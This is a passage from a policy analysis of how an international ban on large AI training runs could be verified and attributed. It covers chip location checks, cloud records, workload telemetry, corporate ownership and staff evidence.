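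The run could also begin and end between two updates, which are 90 days apart. If it is equally likely to start on any day, the chance of this is two in three. The transfer notices are meant to fill this gap, but only honest owners will send them.

Custody records are weakest for chips that have left official channels. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that traces illicit trade, finds that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, partly through universities and shipments via Southeast Asia. Sales records can be misleading even for lawful trade. For example, Singapore accounts for a large share of Nvidia's revenue but a tiny share of the chips in use. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* relays a report that American investigators secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments. A tracker can show where a crate went, but someone may then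 remove the chips and send them elsewhere.

Under Article VII of the draft, parties also accept continuous monitoring of how declared clusters use their chips. The verifier may station inspectors and cameras on site, measure power, heat and network traffic, and require operators to declare their computing jobs. It can then rerun some of those jobs to check the declarations. If it cannot tell whether chips are doing prohibited work, they must be switched off. Monitoring should therefore reveal a prohibited run in a declared facility, and the verifier would already know its location. Finding the location is mainly a problem for undeclared clusters.

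### Looking for an undeclared cluster

Very large data centers are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The running case, with 2,000 chips, falls in the uncertain range.

Satellites can photograph a new building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, and thermal images can show its heat. These images wouldn't help much if the developer's chips filled one hall of a large commercial site, because their three megawatts would be 3% of the load at a 100-megawatt campus, less than the ordinary variation on a hot day.

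Electricity records are more useful for checking what an operator has declared. If 2,000 chips use three megawatts, including cooling, that is 1.5 kilowatts per chip. An operator that declared 500 similar chips should be using about 0.75 megawatts, so a meter reading of three megawatts would give inspectors a good reason to visit. The host state can get these records from the electricity company, while other governments usually have to ask for them.

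An inspection can settle more than any remote method, because inspectors can count the chips, read their serial numbers and see which servers the cables connect. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes an American bill for requiring only "periodic" audits, because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence first. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound and applies equally to a treaty.

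Finding an undeclared cluster would matter even if nobody could prove what it had computed. Article V obliges each party to ensure that large clusters in its jurisdiction are in declared facilities, so the host would already have to answer for a possible breach. But a court might read "ensure" as requiring due diligence rather than a guarantee, as the judges who advised on deep-sea mining did when they considered a state's responsibility to ensure a company's compliance. The host could then defend itself by showing that it had searched properly.

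### How a delay check works

A verifier can also estimate a chip's location remotely by measuring how long the chip takes to respond to a message. Satellite positioning is a poor alternative because its signals are easy to fake and reception inside data centers is unreliable.

The check uses servers at known locations, called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key so that another machine cannot answer for it. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so the greatest possible distance is

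distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond.

If the answer arrives after 1 millisecond, the chip is at most 0.5 × 200 = 100 km away. It is probably closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay.

A later document, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how this would work in practice. Several landmarks each measure the delay, typically 20 times, and keep the fastest result, since congestion can only slow a message down. Each result gives a circle around a landmark, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. The verifier repeats the test over hours or days before treating an odd result as suspicious.

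Suppose a landmark in central Singapore gets an answer in 1 millisecond. The table shows which places this rules out, using approximate straight-line distances.

| Possible location of the chip | Distance from the landmark | Shortest possible round trip in fiber | Ruled out by a 1 ms answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 25 km | 0.25 ms | No |
| Batam, Indonesia | 30 km | 0.3 ms | No |
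| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 300 km | 3 ms | Yes |
| Jakarta, Indonesia | 900 km | 9 ms | Yes |
| Beijing, China | 4,500 km | 45 ms | Yes |

The check easily rules out Beijing. Even if the signal traveled by radio at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, the circle would have a radius of 150 kilometers, and Kuala Lumpur would still be outside it. If China were accused of hosting the run and the right chips had responded this quickly throughout the month, it would have a strong defense.

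But the 100 km circle covers all of Singapore and parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. The Malaysian state of Johor is across a narrow strait, so a landmark in northern Singapore could be closer to a data center in Johor than to one in southwest Singapore. More landmarks on both sides would help. According to IAPS, the best recent methods have a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful, but half of the estimates are further off. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. With either level of accuracy, the verifier would have to send someone to the building to be sure which side of the strait it was on.

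In the meantime, Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia could each check their own registers for the serial numbers, and the two without the chips could clear themselves quickly.

A slow answer proves much less than a fast one. IAPS gives an average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai of about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are around nine times as far apart. By the formula, an answer that took 356 milliseconds could have come from 35,600 km away. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the measurement rules out no location. A verifier could insist on fast answers, but IAPS expects that many chips in their declared locations would then fail the test, perhaps more than half. A failed check should therefore prompt an inspection before anyone makes an accusation.

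Anyone who controls the chip's network connection can also interfere with the timing. Adding delay makes the location estimate less precise, and unusually fast private connections can make it wrong. IAPS concludes that delay checks would deter companies that fear getting caught, but are unreliable against a determined government. This is a problem for attribution because a government that directed the run has the strongest reason to disguise the run's location and the most resources to do it.

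The check also locates whatever holds the secret key, which may not be the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel point out that someone with physical access might extract the key from the chip. They propose identifying each chip by small variations in its hardware instead. Their prototype recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

### Location features and the American bill

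Fleet Intelligence, a tool Nvidia introduced in 2025, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. It uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool covers more than 100,000 data center chips so far, and Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

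Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or what would happen to a company that refused. It also relays a report that the signed messages the tool relies on work only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. If the cluster in the running case consisted of actual H100s, which are older, the tool might not work on them.

Congress may soon make some kind of check compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman quotes a version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the department a year to do this. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. The department could choose on-site audits or inventories instead of a delay check.

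In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that chip tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, but its own tracking requirement, announced less than three weeks later, makes his account more believable.

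On December 3, Senator Tim Scott approved adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has good prospects, but it is not yet law.

Even if the bill passes, it would only partly meet the needs of a training ban. American officials want to know whether a chip has reached a forbidden country, but a verifier also needs to know which permitted country it is in. Those officials have less reason to pay for the extra landmarks needed to tell a chip in Singapore from one in Johor. The bill covers exported chips, so it would not locate a run inside the United States, and it could not locate one on chips made in China.

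Other governments would also have to trust the data. The records now support audits by an American agency, and China would have good reason to question them if the United States used them to accuse it of hosting a run. An AI agreement could let the verifier operate the landmarks and give both governments the raw measurements. The agreement would also have to protect landmarks inside a suspected host state, where officials might tamper with them.

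The bill and the MIRI draft also differ in what happens when a check fails. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, the bill states that it does not require a kill switch or any mechanism that blocks a chip outside a permitted area. The MIRI draft lists remote deactivation among the verifier's possible tools. A verifier with only the features required by the American bill could find that chips were in the wrong place, but would depend on the host to turn them off.

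### When the run has no single place

A developer can train one model at several sites at once. In one common arrangement, each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data, and the sites regularly exchange their changes so that every copy learns from all the data. Slow connections between sites waste some computing time, but this may not matter much to someone who wants to evade a ban. If the 2,000 chips in the running case did a quarter less useful work per day, they would pass 10^24 operations after about 20 days instead of 15.

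Splitting a run across two or three large sites would not make its location much harder to prove. Each site would be far above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so each host should have it in its register. A treaty could also add the sites together, as the American export rule does for "linked data centers".

Many small sites are a more serious problem. In theory, the developer could divide the chips in the running case into 125 groups of 16. Each group would perform about 1.6 × 10^22 operations, less than a sixtieth of the limit. The draft would still count them as one large cluster, because its definition includes chips that are networked to work together. But an inspector who found one site would see only 16 chips, a number the draft allows outside declared facilities, and would have to prove that they were connected to the rest.

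MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains how the institute tightened its definition for this reason. The original limit counted only computing speed. The revised one also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. This tightens the limit on older chips such as Nvidia's A100, whose 80-gigabyte version has as much memory as an H100 but less than a third of the speed. The speed limit alone would allow a cluster of about 50 A100s, and the memory limit reduces that to 16.

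MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a near-frontier model and requires five times as many sites. Such a run would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would visit each one. MIRI concludes that, with surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers as well, the operation would be very unlikely to stay secret.

These figures are rough, because they come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody had tried. The conclusion is also less convincing for the running case than for a frontier model, because a small, loyal team could look after 125 sites and few of the landlords would have reason to be suspicious.

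Even if the verifier found all 125 sites, it would still have to decide where the run took place. It could choose the country of the server that coordinates the exchanges, but that server might be the only part of the project there, and the developer could move it in an afternoon. The country with the most chips would be a more sensible choice, unless the chips were spread evenly among countries.

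This also exposes a gap in the list of links suggested for the running case, which counts a state as a host if at least a tenth of the computing took place there. If the developer divided the chips equally among 15 countries, each would have less than 7%, and the run would have no host state. The agreement could close the gap by requiring every country with a site to hand over its records and shut the site down, however small its share. Blame should be harder to establish than these duties. A government that overlooked eight rooms with 16 chips each was not necessarily careless, but it probably was if it ignored a landlord's report about one of them.

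### What each view of responsibility gains from location

The host view depends most on this evidence, because without a location there is no host to hold responsible. A register entry also helps show what the host knew. If there is no entry, electricity records that the host never checked could count against the host.

If all the linked states are held jointly responsible, location evidence can identify up to two of the five. The building's location identifies the host state, and a chip's serial number identifies the owner state if the register names the owner. To work out each state's share of the run, the verifier also needs dated counts of the chips at each site, so a register that records only that a building "contains AI chips" would not be enough.

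Location is much less useful for identifying the home state. The buyer's name may identify the developer if the developer bought its own chips, but in the running case it identifies a leasing company in another country. The home state could even use the evidence in its defense by pointing out that every chip was abroad and that its inspectors had no right to enter the building.

The location of chips is least useful to those who hold that a state is responsible only for a run it directed. A state-owned site is only a reason to investigate further, and a government that ordered a run could place it in an ordinary commercial data center abroad, where the location would suggest that someone else was responsible.

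The Georgetown researchers say a delay check cannot show who is using a chip, Voltgrid News reports. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* likewise puts remote use of chips in permitted countries outside the scope of its system. In the running case, a verifier with matching serial numbers, a month of precise delay measurements and a photograph of every server would know which building the chips were in and perhaps who owned them. But the same evidence would fit a month of lawful work for a hospital, a private developer's prohibited run, or a run that a foreign ministry had ordered.

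## What cloud contracts and usage records can prove

To identify who used a cluster, a verifier has to follow the contracts for the chips and compare them with records of what the chips did. In the running case, suppose the chip owner is a leasing company that rents its 2,000 chips to a cloud provider. The provider keeps them in the data center operator's building and sells time on them to a reseller, which rents them to the developer's subsidiary for a month. Each company deals only with its neighbors in this chain, so the chip owner may never have heard of the developer.

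| Company | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | The lease, the rent it receives, the serial numbers | Who used the chips |
| Data center operator | Electricity use, visitors, the volume of traffic leaving the building | The customer's account and software |
| Cloud provider | Which account had which chips and when, login addresses, traffic between servers | The customer's code and data, and perhaps its name |
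| Reseller | The customer's name, order and payments | Activity on the chips |
| Subsidiary | The job schedule, code, data and finished model | Perhaps the reasons for the parent's decision |

The verifier would start with a chip's serial number and use it to find the owner, if the register lists one. The lease then identifies the cloud provider, whose allocation log shows which account had the chip on which dates. The dates matter because several customers may use the same chip in one month. The reseller's books show the name behind the account.

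The reseller is the easiest company to overlook because it needs no chips or building and could be in a sixth country that isn't on the list of linked states suggested earlier. The agreement could close this gap by requiring cloud providers to collect the final customer's name from every reseller.

Chips themselves often pass through similar chains. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world, and they consider it infeasible to follow every chip's full paper trail. Investigating one run is easier because the verifier starts with 250 servers in a known building.

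### What each record proves

A contract shows who agreed to pay and for what, but not what ran on the chips, and its stated purpose may be false. Checking that purpose against the customer's line of business helps only a little, since Avellar and Grunewald expect sophisticated buyers to set up or acquire companies that would plausibly need a lot of computing.

Payment records can also show who funded the run. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the subsidiary must pay $2.9 million, and bank records may show that the money came from the parent. But paying for the work does not prove control over it. An investor may have covered the bill, or the provider may have given the developer free credits to win its business.

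*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) warns that customers can fake much of the identity data that cloud providers record, such as names, billing addresses and internet addresses. Billing data on hardware type and hours of use is very hard for a customer to alter. A provider helping the customer could still alter its own billing records, so the verifier should compare them with the operator's electricity meter readings.

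Login records are especially likely to mislead in a dispute between governments. An internet address gives the location of the last computer in a connection. If a researcher in the staff state works through a company server in the home state, her login appears to come from the home state. The account name is not much more reliable, because colleagues may share an account and software can log in automatically.

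A job schedule shows when a job started, how many servers it used and which account submitted it. The user chooses the job's name, so a job called "climate-test" could be any kind of computation.

Chip-hours can set an upper limit on the size of a run. The subsidiary's bill for 1.44 million chip-hours would allow about 5.1 × 10^24 operations at the H100's peak 16-bit rate. The bill therefore proves that a prohibited run was possible, but at less than 20% utilization the same bill would fit a lawful one. To reach the limit at full speed, a customer needs at least

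10^24 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 3,600) ≈ 281,000 chip-hours,

or about half that in 8-bit arithmetic. A customer that rented fewer could not have broken the ban with those chips alone. But it might have rented others elsewhere, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that customers can split their work among providers or jurisdictions.

To find out what the chips were doing, the verifier needs measurements from the machines. According to Heim and colleagues, large training runs probably have a recognizable pattern: the chips work at a fairly constant rate, the servers exchange data in characteristic ways, and little traffic goes to the internet.

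An ordinary electricity meter cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or financial modeling, but finer power measurements can. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes an experiment that sampled the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. These measurements distinguished training from the use of finished models and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

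In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded data that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy without access to the model or its data, though accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. It also misclassified about 3% of other work as training, so a verifier checking 1,000 clusters that were doing no training could expect about 30 false alarms. A positive result should therefore prompt questions before any accusation.

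These readings are useful only if someone saved them during the run. They also show that chips were training, but not how many models they trained. A developer could use the chip-hours needed for one model with 2 × 10^24 operations to train ten models with 2 × 10^23 each. Under the MIRI draft, the developer would need approval for each of the ten, but none would exceed 10^24 operations.

Even a complete set of records would not show who decided to train the model or whether they meant to exceed the limit. If the logs prove that the lead researcher's account started the job, she may still have been following the parent company's plan or a ministry's order, or she may have expected lower utilization and meant to stay within the limit. Internal messages and interviews with staff are better evidence of both.

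### Bare leases and managed services

How much a cloud provider knows depends on what it sells. In a bare lease, which the industry calls infrastructure as a service, the provider supplies machines and the customer installs its own software. The provider knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long. Heim and colleagues explain that, by design, it usually cannot inspect the customer's code or data.

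In a managed training service, the provider supplies the training software as well as the chips, and may run the job itself. If a customer orders a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens, the provider can estimate before the job starts that it will take about 2.1 × 10^24 operations and break the ban. A company that only leases chips to the same customer might see only that 2,000 chips are busy.

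The name of the service doesn't establish what the provider knew, though. Some companies that lease bare hardware send engineers to help a customer's job run faster, and those engineers may learn the model's size. Commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect detailed measurements of chip activity to improve their services. A provider that did so could not easily claim to have known only the hours it billed.

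A cloud provider held responsible only for what it actually knew would have a reason not to investigate, as would a host state held to the same standard. American export guidance addresses this problem for chip sellers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, an exporter must ask questions when a sale shows warning signs, and must not "self-blind" by avoiding information. A training ban could apply the same rule to cloud providers. In the running case, the provider would have good reason to ask questions when a new company with no products rents 2,000 chips for exactly 30 days.

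### Is the provider or the user to blame?

These records should help establish whether the cloud provider or its user is to blame for a violation and whether a government backed it, the two questions that Baker and colleagues raise. For both, they suggest a reporting duty under which a failure to report would count as a sign of complicity.

A managed service that said nothing about a job of 2.1 × 10^24 operations was probably complicit or very careless. Silence from a company that only leased out the hardware is much weaker evidence of either, unless its own monitoring had flagged the job as training.

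A provider's report also needs checking, because a guilty provider could take the customer's money for three weeks, then report the customer and claim to have uncovered the violation. The verifier should compare the date of the report with the provider's internal alerts. If an engineer opened a ticket about the job on day 4 but the provider did not report it until day 21, the provider would have to explain the delay.

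For unclear cases, Baker and colleagues suggest steps of increasing severity: asking for clarification, opening a focused investigation, demanding more intrusive checks, pausing the cluster, and imposing partial penalties. In the example case, a pause would be a sensible early step because it would stop the run while the parties determine who is responsible. Five days of idle chips would cost about $480,000 at the assumed price. A pause that began on day 10 would also keep the run below the limit.

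The reporting duty is less useful for identifying which government was responsible. It can expose a host government that protected the run, but if a ministry in the home state ordered the training, the order and the money may never have passed through the host state. Baker and colleagues also list financial audits, which check whether an organization's income and spending add up. An audit might reveal that the ministry had paid to rent the compute, but they treat audits only as a supplement because people can forge the documents.

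### Checking the workload without seeing the model

Developers will not want to hand a foreign inspector their model's parameters, called weights, because anyone with a copy could use the model. Baker and colleagues describe ways to check a declared job without taking the weights away.

A workload certificate is a record that chips sign as they work, confirming that particular code and data produced a particular model. Developers have already built a limited version, but it depends on security features inside the chips. Baker and colleagues describe several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated such features at leading companies.

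Another way is to repeat part of the work. The developer declares its code, data and checkpoints, and trusted computers rerun randomly chosen segments to see whether they get approximately the same results. If the developer in the running case saved a checkpoint every hour, its run would have 720 segments. If a tenth of them were false, a check of 30 segments would find at least one

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

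of the time, with about 4% of the original computing. Both sides would guard the computers that do this, and little more than the result of the check would leave the room.

The developer might try to fabricate records after an accusation. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes a system that would make this harder. Devices on the network cables copy the data passing between servers. The cluster's operator keeps the copy, and the verifier receives only a signed hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy but does not reveal its contents. The verifier can later pick records at random, have the operator open them in a sealed facility, and use the hash to check whether they are the originals.

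This evidence ties a computation to particular chips at a particular time, but not to a person or a company. To connect it to a declared user, the cloud provider could include the account's identifier in each record, and the customer could sign a declaration of the job before starting it. The provider could not then quietly reassign the job to another customer, and the subsidiary would find it hard to deny that the job was its own. The subsidiary could still claim that someone had stolen its signing key, but it should have noticed the bill for a month's use of 2,000 chips.

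A hash that fails to match does not prove cheating either. Cankaya notes that a cosmic ray flipping a bit or a software fault could cause the mismatch, and wants rival governments to agree beforehand on how to investigate and decide whether it was error or malice. Without such an agreement, a government caught cheating could always blame a malfunction.

These methods work best on jobs that someone has declared. If the subsidiary declared nothing, the methods could show that the chips had done unexplained work, but the verifier would still need the account records to find out whose work it was.

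### Duties to identify customers

The chain of records is only as reliable as its identification of the customer. Under Executive Order 14110 of 2023, the United States planned to require cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed identification rules in early 2024, as Heim and colleagues describe, but had not finalized them when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

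Some newer American duties are conditions on chip exports instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, allows case-by-case review, rather than a presumption of denial, for exports to China or Macau of chips at about the H200's level or below. To qualify, an exporter must find out how the company receiving the chips checks its customers and report this to the bureau.

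The exporter also has to list the intended remote users who would rent the chips as bare infrastructure, if they or their ultimate parent's headquarters are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that the recipient will not transfer weights trained on them to any user not named in the license application, unless the bureau authorizes it. Few other records would link a customer to the model weights it received.

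In the running case, the rule would help only if the chips had gone to China or Macau by this route. It would not list a subsidiary with a French parent. The exporter also names the expected users before shipping the chips, but a different customer may be using them a year later. The November 2026 license rule applies to data centers in other countries, but Morrison Foerster explains that it depends on what the supplier knows at the time of each transaction.

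A training ban could use the list without its limits. Every cloud provider would record the final customer and its ultimate parent before renting out more than a certain number of chips, wherever they were, and update the record when the customer changed. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest extra checks like those banks make on risky clients, including checks on who ultimately owns the company.

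### Getting records from another country

Investigators may be unable to obtain even accurate records. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that American officials can trace chips through foreign companies without formal cooperation between governments, because the officials would need access to those companies' books. Investigators in the running case face the same problem in up to six countries.

Cloud contracts usually promise confidentiality, with an exception for legal demands. An international verifier is not a government, so a provider might reply that the verifier's letter is only a request. Each state party would have to pass a law making the verifier's demands binding on companies in its territory.

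Governments also disagree about who may demand data. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide to AI models for scientists who don't program, warns that American law can compel US-based providers to disclose data they store in Europe. That law, the CLOUD Act of 2018, covers data a provider controls, wherever it is stored. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, although the regulation permits some transfers on other grounds. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval.

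A provider can therefore face conflicting orders. If an American court demanded login records from an American company's servers in Shanghai, and the Chinese government refused to let the company hand them over, the company would have to break one country's law. Its failure to produce the records would be very weak evidence that it had helped the developer.

The AI agreement could solve much of this by serving as the international agreement that European law requires and by having each government approve certain disclosures in advance. Disclosure should start with the least sensitive records, such as a customer's total chip-hours, which are not normally personal data. The names and login addresses of the customer's employees are personal data, but the verifier would not need the names if the total were too small for a prohibited run and the customer had no chips elsewhere.

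A bigger problem is that companies delete usage logs sooner than invoices. American export rules require records to be kept for five years, but *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that Google keeps similar logs for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. Those logs cover people who use finished models. Companies that rent out machines may keep logs for different periods, but the figures give an idea of how quickly evidence can disappear.

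Suppose the cloud provider in the running case deleted its logs after 30 days, and the verifier asked for them 16 days after the run ended. The remaining logs would cover only the last 14 days of training, or about 9.6 × 10^23 operations. That is just under the limit, so the run would look lawful from the logs alone. The invoice would still show who had rented the chips for the whole month.

The remedy is to preserve the records first and argue about disclosure afterward. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime lets one party ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while the requesting party prepares a formal request for it. The United States has joined that convention but China has not, so an AI agreement would need its own preservation rule. On the day it received notice of a suspected run, the host state could order the cloud provider to stop deleting logs.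 The provider would not have to show them to anyone yet.

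## What ownership, management and staff can prove

Suppose investigators in the running case learn from cloud records that a subsidiary registered in a fifth country rented the chips. They still don't know who decided to train the model. To find out, they have to establish who controls the subsidiary and what its managers and researchers did.

### How investigators find out who controls a company

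Investigators usually start with the share register, which lists a company's shareholders. Those shareholders may be other companies, or nominees who hold shares for someone else, so investigators trace the ownership up to the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. Many countries require companies to identify anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, a threshold that four partners with exactly 25% each would not exceed. This information is not always public. Singapore lets law enforcement agencies search its central register of controllers but not the public, so a foreign investigator needs the Singapore government's help.

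Votes don't always match shares. A founder who owns 15% of a company has 64% of the votes if each of the founder's shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one. A company's constitution normally sets out such rights, but shareholders may also agree privately to vote together.

The power to appoint and dismiss a company's directors is often better evidence of who controls it than the directors' names. Singapore requires every company to have at least one director who lives there, and foreign owners commonly hire a local professional to fill the post. Such a director may sign the accounts of many companies without deciding what any of them does.

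Lenders can have as much influence as shareholders. If the subsidiary in the running case borrowed the $2.9 million for its rent, the loan agreement might let the lender veto large contracts or seize assets after a missed payment. Ordinary banks ask for similar terms, so investigators would need to find out whether the lender had used these powers to influence the run.

The best evidence is usually a record of day-to-day instructions. Budgets, messages and minutes can show who chose the number of chips and whose permission the project manager needed to start. Disagreements are especially informative. If the subsidiary's managers wanted to stop on day 12 and the parent made them continue, that exchange is better evidence of control than years of unanimous votes. If the order to continue came from a ministry, it would also help to show that a state had directed that particular run.

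### A short chain with two answers

Suppose the parent owns half of a holding company, which owns half of the subsidiary. The parent is entitled to only a quarter of the subsidiary's profits. But if a rule covers the parent and every company at least 50% owned by a covered company, it covers the holding company and therefore the subsidiary. The parent may control neither of them, since the other owners can block its proposals at both levels.

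The table compares this chain with three other arrangements. It assumes that the rule covers the parent and, in the last row, both rival firms.

| Who owns the subsidiary | Does a 50% threshold reach it? | Who actually controls it? |
|---|---|---|
| The parent owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the subsidiary | Yes | Perhaps nobody, if the owners disagree |
| The parent owns 49%, appoints three of the five directors and approves the budget, while 51 investors own 1% each | No | The parent |
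| The parent owns 60% but has given its votes to the founder, who owns the rest | Yes | The founder |
| Two rival firms own 30% and 25%, and the managers own 45% | Yes, if the rule adds the rivals' shares together | Probably the managers, unless the rivals cooperate |

A 50 percent ownership threshold is far easier to apply than a test of actual control. A cloud provider can check a share register in an afternoon, whereas proving actual control requires internal documents that the customer may refuse to hand over. But the threshold is also easy to evade, since an owner with exactly half the shares can drop below it by selling one.

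An AI agreement could presume that an owner with at least half of a company's shares controls it, unless that owner proves otherwise, and also let investigators show that a smaller owner controls it. The presumption would save time in ordinary cases, and the second test would cover a parent company that holds only 49% of the shares but is still in control.

### The American affiliates rule

In September 2025, the United States adopted a 50% ownership threshold for its Entity List, which names foreign companies and organizations that need a license to receive certain American goods and technology. Until then, the restrictions generally did not apply to a listed company's subsidiary unless the list named the subsidiary too, so a listed company could keep buying through a new subsidiary.

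According to a Federal Register notice's summary, the "affiliates rule" automatically applies the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed entities. The rule adds together the shares held by different listed owners. It also counts shares held by unlisted companies that are themselves restricted because of their owners, so it covers ownership chains like the one above.

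The rule was in effect for about six weeks before the Commerce Department suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025. The department expected the suspension to save exporters 245 license applications. The suspension was due to end on November 10, 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it through January 10, 2027. As of early December 2026, the rule is not in effect, but it will return in January unless the department acts again.

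The bureau's notice gives no diplomatic reason for the extension, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links it to the truce between the two governments. On November 9 China also extended for two months its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that this was part of carrying out what the two sides agreed in trade talks.

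A training ban would need a definition of ownership that no single party could suspend during trade talks. Otherwise, a subsidiary might count as part of a developer one month and as an independent company the next.

The affiliates rule also works in the opposite direction from the ultimate-parent test. It extends restrictions from a blacklisted owner down to its subsidiaries, whereas the ultimate-parent test traces a customer up to its ultimate parent's headquarters. Blacklisting a subsidiary does not restrict its parent, even if the parent made all the decisions.

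### What staff records can show

Ownership can show who was able to order the run, but investigators also need to know who took part. Developers usually keep their software in a repository that records each change, its author and its date. Git, the most widely used system, takes the name and date from the author's computer, and anyone can change them. A digital signature or the server's record of uploads is more reliable.

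Writing code is weak evidence of responsibility. Much training software is free to download, and an engineer may have written a useful component years earlier for a lawful project. The settings file for the run is stronger evidence. If it specifies 70 billion parameters, 5 trillion tokens and 2,000 chips, the person who wrote it had enough information to work out that the run would break the ban.

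Access to the weights can help show who the developer trained the model for. Investigators should find out who could download, copy or delete the weights, and since when. If a ministry's account had access from the first day, the ministry probably knew about the project and may have commissioned it. If the ministry first received access three months after the run, it may just have bought the finished model.

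Approval records link the run to management. A company that requires a senior executive to sign any contract above $1 million should have that executive's signature on the chip rental. The executive may have seen only the cost, though, so investigators should also look for the proposal submitted with the contract. If the proposal gave the planned number of operations, the executive could hardly claim to have thought the run was small.

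Investigators can establish where people worked by comparing payroll and tax records with office entry logs, travel bookings and border records. One source is rarely enough, because the subsidiary may employ a researcher on paper while she works from one of the parent company's offices in another country. The state where the staff are based also needs this evidence, because it could not otherwise show that the person who enlarged the run was abroad that week.

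### Interviews and whistleblowers

Interviews can explain what the records leave unclear, such as whether the lead researcher expected utilization below 20%. Investigators should question people separately and early, before they can agree on a story, and compare their answers with the documents.

A witness may not feel free to speak if the investigators suspect her own government. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview facility staff with representatives of the inspected state present. Their presence protects the state's legitimate secrets, but a researcher is unlikely to describe a ministry's orders in front of one of its officials.

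In 2002 the UN Security Council tried a stronger rule in Iraq. Resolution 1441 allowed weapons inspectors to interview Iraqis in private and to take them and their families abroad for interviews. In January 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the council that his team had asked 11 people in Baghdad for interviews. None had agreed to speak without an Iraqi official present, or anywhere other than the government's monitoring office. Blix suggested they might have wanted proof that they had said nothing the authorities disliked.

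Dispersal could make it easier to interview staff. If the researchers already live in the staff state, they can talk to investigators outside the home government's immediate reach without making a conspicuous journey.

A whistleblower may also reveal the run before anyone else notices it, and Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs in their system of verification. The chance of this depends on how many people understand what they are working on. Suppose each person who knows the size of the run has a 5% chance of reporting it during the month, independently of the others. With 20 such people, the chance of at least one report is

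1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

If only four people know, it falls to about 19%. These figures are only illustrative, because colleagues influence one another, but they show why a developer with something to hide might split the work among offices and tell each office only about its own part.

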